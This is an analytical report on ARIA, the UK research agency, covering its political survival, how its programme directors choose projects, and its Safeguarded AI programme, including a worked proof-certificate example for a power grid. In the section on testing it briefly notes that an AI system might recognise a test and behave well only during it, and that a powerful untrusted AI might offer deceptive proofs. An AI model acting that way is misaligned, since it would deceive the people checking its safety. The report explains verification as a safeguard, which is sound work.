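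A government that wants a policy to last has the problem that everybody knows it can change its mind. Its promise becomes a "credible commitment", in the language of political science, if breaking it would be costly. Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, explain how an arm's-length body can supply the cost. They are mainly interested in regulators, but the argument is general:

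1. Some policies work only if people expect them to last. An investor will hesitate to build a power station if the price rules may change next year.
2. The government's word is not enough, because it may later be tempted to change the rules, or may lose an election.
3. The government can hand the decisions to a body that does not share the temptation.
4. Later ministers can still abolish the body, but they pay for it in parliamentary time, votes or reputation.
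5. If the price is higher than the gain, they leave the body alone, and people who foresee this can rely on the policy.

ARIA mainly has to convince scientists that the promise will hold. A researcher who leaves a secure job for a risky programme wants some assurance that the next minister will not cancel it.

The argument fails if closing the body is easy. Lewis (2004) points out in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* that a party insulates an agency because it fears losing power, but a rival who wins power may also win the votes to remove the insulation. Removing it is difficult in the United States, where a new law has to get through two chambers and past the president, and often needs more than a bare majority. Congress also has a reason to defend agencies it has shielded from the president, because they tend to do what Congress wants.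 Lewis studied agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that the insulated ones lasted significantly longer.

Britain has no equivalent of this protection, because a government with a majority can repeal the law that set up a body. Lewis cites Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell, who argue that legal structure is therefore a poor way to protect a policy in a two-party parliamentary system. They think politicians can protect a policy better by delivering its benefits early, spreading them widely, and organising the people who receive them.

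ARIA does rather badly by these standards. Its planned funding is weighted towards later years, and the benefits of its research may take even longer to arrive. It does spread its money among universities and companies, but universities as a group get far more from UKRI and might not object loudly if a minister moved ARIA's budget to UKRI.

Greasley and Hanretty think the parliamentary objection is too absolute, because even a body that a majority can abolish adds some credibility by making a broken promise more embarrassing. They give the example of the Food Standards Agency, which a Labour government set up in 2000 after a decade of food scares. The coalition government reportedly considered abolishing it in 2010, but kept it and took away its responsibility for food labelling and authenticity. When ready meals sold as beef were later found to contain horse meat, the National Audit Office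 and the chair of a parliamentary committee linked the scandal to those changes.

A minister who closed ARIA would run much less risk of this kind, because nobody would know what it would have discovered.

### Do new ministers close what their predecessors opened?

James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 in *The Politics of Agency Death*. They used survival models, which estimate how different factors change the risk that a surviving agency will end in a given year. They found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that drew media attention. Agencies that did badly against their targets were no more likely to close, and replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced. Agencies that relied less on money voted by Parliament were somewhat less likely to close.

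These findings suggest that good results would not necessarily save ARIA and that a controversial programme could endanger it. ARIA also depends almost entirely on its government grant. But it is harder to close than an executive agency, which a minister can normally close without a new law.

Greasley and Hanretty excluded executive agencies and looked at bodies more like ARIA. Their sample was 723 British bodies between 1985 and 2008, of which 420 ended. They used budget speeches to place each government on a left-right scale, then measured the distance between the government that created a body and the one in power at the time.

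They expected distance to make a large difference but found almost none. An increase of one standard deviation in distance raised the yearly risk by an estimated 0.1%, with a margin of error from about 11% lower to 12% higher. *Agency termination in the UK* (O'Leary, 2015) reached a similar conclusion about the coalition's 2010 review of public bodies. Bodies that dated from Labour governments were not significantly more likely to be listed for closure than those from Conservative ones.

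These results may be compatible with those of James and colleagues. A new minister may want to make a mark whatever the previous minister's party, and a left-right scale would not measure that. Executive agencies are the easiest bodies to make a mark on. If this is right, a new science minister from the same party could be as dangerous to ARIA as a change of government.

Party matters much more in the United States. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) followed 426 federal agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 251 had ended by the end of 1997. (That is 59%, although the paper gives 62%.) An agency's yearly risk of ending was about 67% higher when the president was from the opposite party to the president in office at its creation. The risk more than tripled if one party had controlled both Congress and the presidency when the agency was created and the other party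 now controlled both.

Party matters less in Britain, which is odd because a majority can legislate more easily there. Parliamentary government cannot fully explain this. Norway is also parliamentary, and *The Politics of Structural Reform*, a thesis on 142 Norwegian agencies between 1980 and 2014, reports a much higher risk of termination after a change of government.

Greasley and Hanretty suggest three possible reasons for the British result. First, governments may not design these bodies to favour their own side. Margaret Thatcher's government created the Independent Television Commission, which refused a licence to an existing broadcaster. She wrote to the broadcaster's chairman that she was heartbroken and painfully aware of her responsibility for the law. Second, governments may hold back because they expect their opponents to retaliate. Third, the bodies may adapt to each new government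 just enough that it has no reason to close them.

If bodies survive by adapting, their survival is a poor measure of their protection from political change. ARIA could last fifty years by quietly dropping whatever ministers disliked, and a study of this kind would count it as a success.

### Legal form, purpose, age and size

Legal form is the most consistent predictor of survival in the British studies. ARIA is an executive non-departmental public body, so it has its own staff and budget and does more than advise. Greasley and Hanretty grouped such bodies with non-ministerial departments and found that their yearly risk of closure was 0.54 times that of advisory bodies. O'Leary found that advisory bodies were nearly five times less likely than other types to survive the 2010 review. But many advisory bodies are just panels of experts without a budget, so the comparison mostly shows that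 organisations are harder to close than committees.

Neither study isolates the effect of having a statute, but Lewis does for the United States. Agencies created by legislation there were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. The effect is probably smaller in Britain, where laws are easier to repeal.

A body's purpose also matters. Greasley and Hanretty found that regulators were about half as likely to be abolished in a given year as bodies that represent groups such as consumers. ARIA is closer to Arts Council England than to a regulator. The Arts Council gives out grants at arm's length from politicians so that people will trust its choices to be fair. Bodies with that sort of purpose had about a quarter less risk than representative ones, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no difference.

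ARIA's youth is harder to interpret. Age had a significant effect in O'Leary's model for the 2010 review, but researchers disagree about the general pattern. According to an old theory, agencies become steadily safer as they get older. According to a newer one, the risk rises at first, because politicians do not close an agency until they have learned what it does, and falls later. The British bodies that Greasley and Hanretty observed from beginning to end had a median lifespan of ten years, an age ARIA will reach in January 2033.

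A small budget may not make an agency much easier to abolish. *Why Perceived Size Matters for Agency Termination* (2016) notes that people generally assume bigger agencies are safer, but that recent research finds size has very little effect. It argues that this research measures only budgets and misses how large people believe an agency to be. ARIA's perceived size is somewhat hard to judge, because its budget is only about 2% of DSIT's planned research spending but sounds like a lot of money to spend on projects that will mostly fail.

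### The closures after 2010

British parties in opposition often promise a "bonfire of the quangos". *Bonfires and Barbecues*, a study of the coalition's reforms, describes a stark gap between this rhetoric and what governments do, and calls quangos "almost flame resistant".

The Conservative-Liberal Democrat coalition made an unusually serious attempt to cut back arm's-length bodies. O'Leary thinks it may have been the largest programme of agency reform any government has proposed at one time. In October 2010 ministers published proposals for 901 bodies. Of these, 192 would stop being public bodies, 118 would merge into 57, and 171 would stay but be substantially reformed. Of the 118 bodies to be merged, 101 were committees that advised on the appointment of magistrates, so the mergers were less dramatic than they sound.

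To survive, a body had to pass one of three tests: performing a precise technical function, making impartial decisions about distributing public money, or establishing facts independently of politicians. ARIA did not exist yet, but it could have made a good case that it met the second test. This might not have been enough, because a House of Commons committee found that departments had applied the tests inconsistently and in some cases perhaps not at all.

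Many of the bodies were established in statute, so ministers needed Parliament to close them. They put the changes into a single bill, which became the Public Bodies Act 2011. O'Leary describes its passage as difficult, with several amendments and significant delays, but it was still much easier than passing a separate Act for each body. A future government could use the same method on ARIA, whose defenders would then have to compete for attention with those of every other body in the bill.

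Some closures took longer, including that of the Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of local councils. Ministers announced its end in August 2010, Parliament passed a separate Act for it in 2014, and it closed in March 2015, almost five years after the announcement. The Institute for Government later cited it as an example of a body ministers had scrapped without properly understanding what it did, according to Civil Service World's *'Disruptive and damaging to morale'*. The same article reports that the number of advisory bodies fell from 500 in 2010 to just over 100.

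### NHS England and the review of 2025

The Labour government elected in 2024 began by targeting one of the largest arm's-length bodies. On 13 March 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that he would abolish NHS England and move its work into the health department, despite the body's statutory basis, enormous budget and twelve-year history.

The statute slowed him down, since the government still needed a bill, which followed in 2026. But ministers started without waiting for Parliament. A new chief executive took over in April 2025 to manage the transition. A minister would find this harder at ARIA, where the chair appoints the chief executive. Yet just announcing ARIA's abolition might do much of the damage, because many of its scientists could find other jobs before Parliament voted.

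In April 2025 the Cabinet Office extended the exercise to the rest of government. It told departments to justify every arm's-length body, more than 300 of them, and said it would close or merge any they could not justify, or take their work back into departments. Those terms covered ARIA. ARIA's right to refuse an early formal review probably did not exempt it, since its sponsor department could answer the Cabinet Office's questions without holding one.

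In August 2025 the department announced that it would absorb another of its bodies, an executive agency called the UK Space Agency, by April 2026. But ARIA won its £1bn settlement two months after the review began, and it was still open in October 2026, when the prime minister and the department that had sponsored it through the review were both gone.

### What the averages imply for ARIA

The 723 bodies in Greasley and Hanretty's study existed for a combined 5,713 years and ended 420 times, or about 7% a year. Executive bodies ended less often than average, at a rate of 4% or 5% a year by a rough calculation from the published figures. At that rate, a new executive body would have about a 60% to 65% chance of lasting ten years.

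At the same rate, ARIA would have roughly a one in five chance of ending before February 2032, when the ten-year bar on dissolving it expires. The actual risk is probably lower while the bar lasts and may rise above the average for a while afterwards.

Many of the endings behind these rates were mergers, splits or replacements. Greasley and Hanretty counted these on the grounds that a new organisation has to earn its reputation again. One of their cases is the Apple and Pear Research Council, an executive body set up in 1989 to fund research for fruit growers. The industry shrank, a review in 2002 criticised the council's performance, and in 2003 the government dissolved it and gave its work to the Horticultural Development Council, which meant research on apples and pears could continue. A minister could similarly hand ARIA's programmes to UKRI, which would preserve much of the research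 but probably not ARIA's freedom to choose what it funds.

Past bodies may also be unlike ARIA. Lewis excluded research institutions from his American sample. The British data up to 2008 come from a period of long single-party governments, and Greasley and Hanretty warn that the pattern may not hold in a less stable period. Probably few of the bodies they studied had ARIA's ten-year bar or its legal permission to fail.

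Even for the bodies they were built on, the models do not predict individual fates very well. Greasley and Hanretty's model correctly identifies which of two bodies will last longer about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. O'Leary could classify 71% of the bodies in the 2010 review correctly, but would have got 63% right without using any information about them. For example, Greasley and Hanretty use the water regulator Ofwat, which had lasted since 1989, to illustrate the kind of body that governments have most reason to keep. In July 2025, after years of public anger about sewage and water companies' debts, the government announced that it would abolish Ofwat.

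## Who decides what ARIA funds?

ARIA's programme directors make most of its funding decisions. The chief executive and the board could legally overrule them at any point, but ARIA hires programme directors because it wants to rely on their judgement.

The idea comes from ARPA and the agencies that copied it. One of these, ARPA-E, is part of the US Department of Energy and has funded high-risk energy research since 2009. ARIA's first chief executive, Ilan Gur, had been one of ARPA-E's first programme directors. The best statistical evidence on how such directors behave comes from ARPA-E, because the agency let researchers examine its confidential files.

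### From a job application to a grant

ARIA chooses programme directors before it chooses ideas. In *Become an ARIA Programme Director*, Fisher (2026) invited applications for a third group of directors and told candidates they did not need a fully formed plan. ARIA will interview candidates online in October and November and meet the finalists on 10 December, and those it hires will start in May 2027. The first two groups, of eight directors each, started in October 2023 and April 2025.

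A new director begins by defining an "opportunity space", a broad area in which they think breakthroughs are likely. ARIA's *Empowering scientists to reach for the edge of the possible* gives three criteria for this area. It should matter greatly to society, be underexplored relative to its potential, and be one where new people or resources could make a difference. The director then discusses the area with researchers and, according to ARIA, uses their comments to write and publish a programme thesis.

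Ammann took over the Safeguarded AI programme from David Dalrymple and then published a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). The thesis lists three tests for any ARIA programme. The programme should aim at something that would change people's view of what is possible or valuable, could bring very large social and economic returns, and is unlikely to happen without ARIA.

Anyone can criticise a thesis, but the director does not have to accept the criticism, and it may come too late. When Ammann invited feedback on the revised thesis in May 2026, ARIA had already decided to move £18m within the programme and had allocated all the money for one of its two technical areas.

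ARIA must also approve the programme and its budget. This is the best opportunity for the chief executive, who answers to Parliament for the money, to say no. ARIA may shrink or reshape programmes at this stage, but it seems to leave few directors without one. All eight directors in the first group got a programme, though two shared one. By March 2026 ARIA had hired sixteen directors and had fifteen programmes, although some directors may run more than one. Hiring a director is therefore probably the most important funding decision ARIA makes.

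The director next invites bids, often in stages. For one part of Safeguarded AI, ARIA's *Funding opportunities* listed £1m for up to five teams in a first phase and a planned £18m for a single non-profit organisation later. ARIA then moved the £18m elsewhere, so a director's plans can change even after applicants have started work.

The winning teams run their own projects day to day, but the director oversees all the projects and can use ARIA's quarterly reviews to extend, change or stop them.

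Nobody outside ARIA can veto a grant, except a minister with a national security reason. In September 2025 an MP asked Gur whether the Economic and Social Research Council, one of UKRI's research councils, could stop ARIA's projects, and he said it could not.

Directors serve for a limited time. ARPA-E's are scientists and engineers on three-year terms, which the agency can renew. A single three-year term would be too short for Safeguarded AI, because the first directors joined ARIA in October 2023 and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, more than four years later.

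### An idea that most experts doubt

A peer-review panel and a programme director may treat a divisive idea differently even if they read the same reviews. Suppose three experts score two proposals out of five. The first gets 4, 4 and 4, and the second gets 5, 5 and 1. A panel will prefer the first if it ranks proposals by average score (4 against 3.7) or wants to avoid serious objections. A programme director who gives most weight to the strongest supporter will choose the second.

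Some evidence suggests that panels are too cautious. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) cites a study by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues in which reviewers were systematically biased against more novel proposals. Scientists may also avoid risk before a panel sees their work. The economists Franzoni and Stephan reviewed the research on this, and found that most of it suggests scientific careers reward playing safe.

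Peer review still has some predictive value. Goldstein and Kearney also cite a study of nearly 30 years of US medical research grants, which found that proposals with better scores produced more papers and citations. A later analysis of the same data found that the scores were useful only for picking out the very best proposals.

ARPA-E is a good place to compare directors with panels because it collects outside reviews of every full proposal and then lets the director ignore them. The director recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. Goldstein and Kearney examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31%. Most of the proposals had between two and four reviews.

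Of 165 finished projects, which had received $393m in total, 55% would have missed out if ARPA-E had funded the proposals with the highest average scores. That share would have been zero if directors had followed the scores exactly, and about 69% if they had chosen at random. By this measure, their choices were closer to a lottery than to a panel's ranking, although the scores did matter. An extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 47 if ARPA-E had ranked by score.

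The directors favoured proposals that at least one reviewer scored highly. Once the top score was taken into account, a low bottom score did a proposal little harm. Between two proposals with the same average score, directors tended to choose the one on which reviewers disagreed more, but this result weakened when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews. Directors also seemed to favour proposals that reviewers called "creative", but this may be a coincidence, since the word was one of fifteen tested and appeared in only 2% of reviews.

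An idea with one passionate supporter and several critics therefore has a better chance with a director than with a panel, but ARIA is no more likely than UKRI to fund an idea that everybody doubts, including the director.

The projects that a panel would have rejected did about as well as the others. Of the 165 projects, 45% led to a publication, 42% to a patent application, and 32% to some commercial progress, such as private investment or a new company. Goldstein and Kearney found few significant differences between projects with high and low scores. The main exception was that projects with an especially hostile reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application.

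But 165 projects are too few to rule out large differences. The estimated rate of patent applications was about 3 percentage points higher for projects with low average scores than for those with high ones, with a margin of error from roughly 20 points lower to 25 points higher. Goldstein and Kearney also could not see what happened to the high-scoring ideas that the directors turned down. The study shows that directors can depart from expert opinion without obviously worse short-term results, but it cannot show that they choose better than a panel, especially if most of the benefit comes from a few huge successes that take decades to appear.

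### Correcting mistakes

A funder that relies on peer review tries to avoid mistakes before it awards a grant, then usually leaves the researchers alone. A programme director can take more risks at the start because they can change course later.

In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used ARPA-E's internal data to study how its staff did this. Staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong. Projects with a shortened timeline or a reduced budget were less likely to produce short-term results than other projects that ended up about the same size.

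This suggests that the staff noticed when projects were failing. It does not prove that they cut the right ones, because losing money or time may itself stop a project from producing results. To settle the question, researchers would need to know what the projects would have achieved if ARPA-E had left them alone.

ARPA-E also gave projects more money and time on average, despite its reputation for stopping failed ones. Among the 165 finished projects in the 2024 paper, the average grant grew from $2.14m to $2.38m and the average length from 2.2 years to 2.7.

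A director's worst mistake would be to base a programme on a bad thesis, because no choice of projects could repair it. UKRI makes thousands of separate funding decisions a year, so one bad decision does little damage. ARIA has only fifteen programmes, and a director who is wrong about the thesis of one could waste tens of millions of pounds. The director is also the person who would normally notice the mistake, and may be reluctant to admit it.

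ARIA partly guards against this with "opportunity seeds", smaller grants for work in a director's area but outside the main programme. An early call in ARIA's *Live programme funding, upcoming launches and a dive into science entrepreneurship* offered up to £500,000 each, about the size of UKRI's average competitive grant, for ideas that "align with or contradict our beliefs". Applicants had to write only three pages and could expect a decision in about three weeks. The seeds are a sensible way to support critics of a thesis, but the ideas still have to fit an area the director has defined.

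### Conflicts of interest

Peer review limits the effect of any one person's conflict of interest, since a biased reviewer is only one of several. It does not remove the problem, and researchers have long complained that reviewers favour their friends. A programme director with a conflict could do more harm, because the director's opinion counts for much more.

At ARPA-E, a director with a conflict of interest over a proposal hands it to another director, who also manages the project if it is funded. ARIA says its directors and other staff may not meet potential applicants one to one while a funding call is open. This prevents a favoured team from getting private advice on its bid.

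The rule does not cover the months before the call, when the director consults researchers about the thesis. A mathematician who convinces the director then that a method is promising will have an advantage over people who prefer a different one. It would be hard to prevent this without preventing useful conversations. In a small field such as the mathematics of AI safety, a director will probably know many of the applicants already, and excluding them all would rule out much of the expertise.

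ARIA publishes the list of winners, so outsiders can check it for favouritism. It is harder to tell whether a better proposal was rejected, because ARIA sometimes gives unsuccessful applicants only general feedback covering everyone who applied. ARIA is also exempt from freedom of information law, so nobody can use that law to demand more.

### How far the American evidence applies

In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) try to define the "ARPA model" and work out where it is useful. They think its essential features are a flexible administration and programme directors with the authority to design programmes, select projects and manage them actively. In their view, it suits research with a definite mission on early-stage technologies, in fields where the existing system is bad at developing new ideas.

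ARIA fits the ARPA model quite well, but it is less clear that it has the right sort of mission. DARPA works for the US military, which can use DARPA's inventions. US law gives ARPA-E goals such as reducing energy imports and emissions. ARIA's directors choose their own goals, and ARIA has no equivalent of the US military to adopt the results. In their 2024 paper, Goldstein and Kearney warn that relying on directors' discretion may be inappropriate for an agency without that kind of mission.

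Azoulay and colleagues wrote four years before ARIA opened, and their paper is mainly an argument about where the model should be used, so it is not evidence that ARIA's directors are good at their jobs. The two studies of ARPA-E are not evidence of this either, because they followed different people choosing energy projects under American law. Patents and new companies may also be poor measures of Safeguarded AI, because some of its most valuable results could be free software or mathematical theory.

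The evidence also comes from a small circle of researchers. Goldstein and Kearney wrote the 2019 paper with two others. Their 2024 paper began as consulting work for the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), an official review by American scientists. Kearney discloses that he is an investor with a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies. These ties don't make the results wrong, but a similar study by an unconnected team would be valuable.

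### Does the model keep politics out?

At ARIA, programme directors choose projects instead of ministers, and expert panels play the same role at UKRI. ARIA's extra protection from ministers comes from its Act, and an agency can have powerful programme directors without that protection.

ARPA-E shows what can happen then. Under the U.S. Code, it is part of the energy department, and the president appoints its director with the Senate's consent. During Donald Trump's first term, the department began checking grants against the administration's priorities, including those ARPA-E had already decided to make. The US government's audit office found that this delayed projects and made it hard for teams to keep or hire staff (GAO's *Department of Energy*, 2018). The White House budget office also proposed ending ARPA-E's funding, arguing that private companies were better placed to pay for such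 research (Goldstein, 2020), but Congress kept the agency going.

In April 2026 the US energy department was deciding whether to keep or change a list of awards that included ARPA-E grants. The Clean Air Task Force, which campaigns for clean energy, complains in *Continued uncertainty* (2026) that the wider review has made projects harder to plan. ARPA-E's directors had chosen the projects but had no power to protect them from the department. A British minister could do something similar at ARIA only through its grant or its board.

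ARIA's funding model may even make a project easier to attack. An official at UKRI can defend an odd-looking grant by saying that an expert panel ranked it highly. At ARIA, the honest defence may be that several experts disliked the idea but one director believed in it. Goldstein and Kearney cite historical research showing that political pressure on US agencies gradually moved power from their staff to outside reviewers. ARIA could come under the same pressure after a few embarrassing grants, and might shift power to outside reviewers without any change to the law.

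Because directors serve limited terms, they have less reason to protect their careers by making safe choices, and they cannot run the same field for decades. But the person who understands a programme best may leave before it has produced much. Regular departures also let ARIA's leaders change the kind of research it funds just by hiring different people. A minister could influence these choices only slowly, through appointments to the board.

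ARIA's safeguards protect a programme better against a director's departure than against a director's bad judgement. A successor can learn the programme's aims from its published thesis, and signed agreements keep the teams working during the handover. Safeguarded AI has already continued through one change of director. ARIA also accepts applications from pairs of co-directors, which makes a programme less dependent on one person, but the first group included only one pair.

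Bad judgement is harder to guard against, because the public can only comment on a thesis and the board sees the programme from a distance. The best check is probably argument among the directors. The National Academies found that ARPA-E's directors expected colleagues to attack their proposals, and that several former directors thought the worst response to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it. ARPA-E required all its directors to be in the office for regular "Program Director Weeks", partly so that they could challenge each other's ideas. But the National Academies relied heavily on interviews with ARPA-E's own people, who may have remembered the arguments as friendlier or more useful than they were.

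ARIA could also make its directors' judgement easier to check. Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks* (2017) reported that the National Academies advised ARPA-E to collect lessons from all its projects, including those it had stopped. ARIA could do the same, and could keep outside experts' scores for every proposal, even when a director overrules them. Independent researchers could then follow both the projects ARIA funded and the ones it rejected, since many of the rejected projects will find money elsewhere. This need not expose confidential information, as Goldstein and Kearney compiled their data during two visits to ARPA-E's offices and removed everything that identified the applicants before they left.

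## What did Safeguarded AI set out to do, and could it work?

Safeguarded AI originally set out to prove a limit on the harm an AI system might do. This could work for narrow systems that engineers already understand well, such as power grid controls. It is much less likely to work for a general-purpose system that interacts freely with people, because nobody can yet describe the world around such a system, or define harm in it, precisely enough for such a proof.

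David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, published the first programme thesis in February 2024. A few months later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen others, described a wider family of similar methods under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent researchers to warn about advanced AI. At the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023, Bengio, Russell, Dalrymple and the physicist Max Tegmark had realised how much their ideas had in common.

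### A model, a specification and a proof

A guaranteed safe AI system needs a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of the environment in which the system acts. For a power grid, it might cover the power lines, generators and possible changes in demand. It has to predict what would happen if the AI took a given action.

The specification defines precisely which outcomes are acceptable, often by limiting the probability of harm. An example from the first thesis sets a limit of one in 10,000 on the chance that an AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. The comparison with doing nothing excludes accidents the controller did not cause. But it also excludes accidents the controller could have prevented and did not, so even a formula that looks reasonable can leave out something important.

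The verifier checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification in the world model. The proof takes the form of a proof certificate, which a small program can check. Finding a certificate may be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough for the checker. People can therefore use a powerful but untrusted AI system to search for the certificate, because the checker rejects any invalid proof, including one designed to deceive.

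The gatekeeper combines these parts. In the first thesis, AI assistants help experts write the world model and the specification, and people review every change. A more powerful AI system then trains a controller for one job and looks for a certificate. The gatekeeper releases the controller only if the certificate passes.

A gatekeeper can also work while the controller is running. Before each action, it checks that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If it cannot confirm this in time, the backup takes over. The backup usually performs worse, but engineers can prove more about its behaviour.

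### Why testing is not enough

AI companies mostly judge a model's safety by testing it. They ask it a fixed set of questions, or have skilled people try to provoke it into doing something dangerous. These tests reveal real problems, but a clean result does not prove there are none. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which testers examined for months before members of the public found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release.

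Random testing can measure the risk, but it takes a lot of tests. To be 95% confident that an AI system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues slightly overstate what testing can show when they suggest that a driverless car that covers a million miles safely probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. A car with exactly that failure rate would have about a 37% chance of covering the distance without a failure.

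A bigger problem is that tests have to resemble real use. Other drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they get used to them. Users can connect an AI model to tools and other programs in far more ways than anyone could try in advance. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only during the test.

A proof covers every case in the world model, including the ones nobody thought to test. It may also be cheaper in the long run. A company has to repeat most of its tests for each new AI model, but it could reuse the specification and much of the world model.

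ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted with those that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer the example of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory. This is a good argument for using theory as well as trial and error, but not quite one for formal proof, because engineers who design a bridge estimate the loads and add a margin of safety rather than prove that it cannot fall.

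The paper recommends keeping testing as part of a mixture of methods, partly because nobody knows whether the more ambitious methods will be ready in time.

### Three doubts and three technical areas

Few researchers were working on guarantees of this kind in 2024. According to the first thesis, this was because most people thought that the method would not work, or that it would take too long and produce something much less valuable than ordinary AI. That made the programme an unusual bet, but a natural one for ARIA. Dalrymple divided it into three technical areas (TAs), each meant to address one of these doubts.

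| Technical area | What it would produce | Doubt it had to answer | Access to the results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TA1, Scaffolding | A language and software for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Open to everyone |
| TA2, Machine learning | AI systems that help to write models, search for certificates and train controllers | A provably safe system could not compete with ordinary AI | Mostly secret |
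| TA3, Applications | Working products in fields such as energy, telecommunications or clinical trials | Nobody would use a provably safe system | Owned by the teams that made them |

The areas depended heavily on one another. The TA3 teams would first draft models by hand to find out what users needed. TA1 would design a common language and then build the software. The language had to serve very different fields at once, because events in one affect another. For instance, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity. TA2 would supply the AI, and TA3 would test the result on real problems.

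TA2 also needed very strong security. An AI system that can reliably find a plan to satisfy any specification can also satisfy a harmful one, so a leak could be dangerous. (ARIA later cancelled this area.)

Under the timetable in ARIA's April 2025 call for TA2 proposals, the theorists were due to finish specifying the language in September 2026, and the engineers were due to finish the software in August or September 2027. The TA3 teams had to deliver products or real-world pilots by the end of 2027, so they would have had only about four months with the finished software, though they could have practised on early versions.

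ARIA's fairly modest immediate goal was to demonstrate AI that was both more effective and more robust than existing methods in at least one narrow field. Dalrymple hoped that governments and companies would eventually agree to use the most powerful AI only inside safeguards of this kind. The first thesis sketches a game-theory model in which they might keep to such an agreement. The agreement would have to make superhuman AI safe to release within 15 years, and safeguarded systems would have to deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. These figures depend on the model's simplified assumptions. A successful trial on a power grid would have been only a small step towards such an agreement.

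### A certificate for a power grid

Suppose an AI system controls part of a power grid, and engineers measure each disturbance on a scale from 0 to 12. A disturbance starts at level 2. At each step it rises by 1 with probability 1/3 or falls by 1 with probability 2/3. The disturbance ends at level 0, and the grid fails if it reaches level 12. The specification allows at most one disturbance in 1,000 to cause a failure.

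The certificate is a formula that gives each level x a score, V(x) = 2^(x−12). The checker has to confirm four facts about it:

1. The score is never negative.
2. The score is 1 at level 12, where the grid fails.
3. At every level in between, the expected score after the next step equals the current score. A rise doubles the score and a fall halves it, so the expected score is 1/3 × 2V(x) + 2/3 × ½V(x) = V(x).
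4. The score is 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, at level 2, where the disturbance starts.

The expected score never changes, so it is still 1/1,024 when the disturbance ends. A disturbance that ends in failure has a final score of 1, and no disturbance has a final score below 0. If more than one disturbance in 1,024 ended in failure, the average final score would be more than 1/1,024, which is impossible. The chance of failure is therefore at most 2^(−10), or about 0.1%, and the gatekeeper lets the controller through.

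A quantity whose expected value never rises is called a supermartingale. Dalrymple wanted the TA1 software to handle certificates based on this idea, among other kinds. The exact chance of failure here is 3 in 4,095, or about 0.07%. The certificate slightly overestimates this chance, which is the safer error, because it leaves out the tiny score that remains at level 0.

The checker does not need to simulate any disturbances or have information about how the formula was found. Random testing would require about 3,000 disturbances without a failure to give 95% confidence of meeting the same limit.

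### What if the model is wrong?

Now suppose the true chance of rising is 0.4 instead of 1/3. The expected score then grows by 10% at each step, and the real chance of failure is about 1%, ten times the certified limit. The proof is still valid for its model, and the gatekeeper would accept it again. An engineer who had watched only 100 steps could not reliably tell 0.4 from 1/3.

Andrew Dickson's main objection, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that proofs are about symbols, and that any guarantee about the physical world is a guarantee about a rough approximation of it. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the onboard software, but they had proved nothing about the landing itself. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission to software.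 Companies have also spent heavily on making driverless cars safe, but none has proved that its cars will not crash.

Dickson doubts that much better models will arrive soon. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. He thinks that predicting precisely whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. Researchers would also need detailed data about the body at the start of the simulation. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says similar proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

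Some of Dickson's criticism is unfair. A commenter on the article pointed out that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which would not require simulating a human body. Dickson also writes as though they wanted to prove a failure rate of zero, but their definition accepts a limit on the probability of failure. However, in the same paper they also imagine an AI system that could bound the risk from any given DNA sequence, and another that could design ways to stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. Dickson's objection to those two systems seems right.

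ARIA planned to avoid the hardest cases. In its first thesis, it looked for applications that scientists already understood in principle and where small errors in the starting data would not ruin the predictions. Power grids and telephone networks fit this description quite well, but the thesis also listed possibilities that do not fit it, such as epidemics and the planning of research.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the general objection by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty. For example, the model can list a person's possible actions without giving their probabilities, and the verifier must then prove that the system is safe for every action on the list.

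Allowing for more uncertainty makes a guarantee more trustworthy but less useful, as the power grid example shows. If the engineers know only that the chance of rising is at most 0.4, they can use the score 1.5^(x−12), whose expected value does not rise for any probability up to 0.4. The certified limit then becomes 1.5^(−10), or about 1.7%. This limit is valid, but it is 17 times what the specification allows, so the gatekeeper would reject the controller.

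Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, automated the search for certificates that hold across a range of unknown probabilities. Their software can also separate the values in that range for which the system meets its specification from those for which it does not, so the engineers would know what they need to measure more accurately. So far they have tried it only on random walks, which are much like the disturbance in this example.

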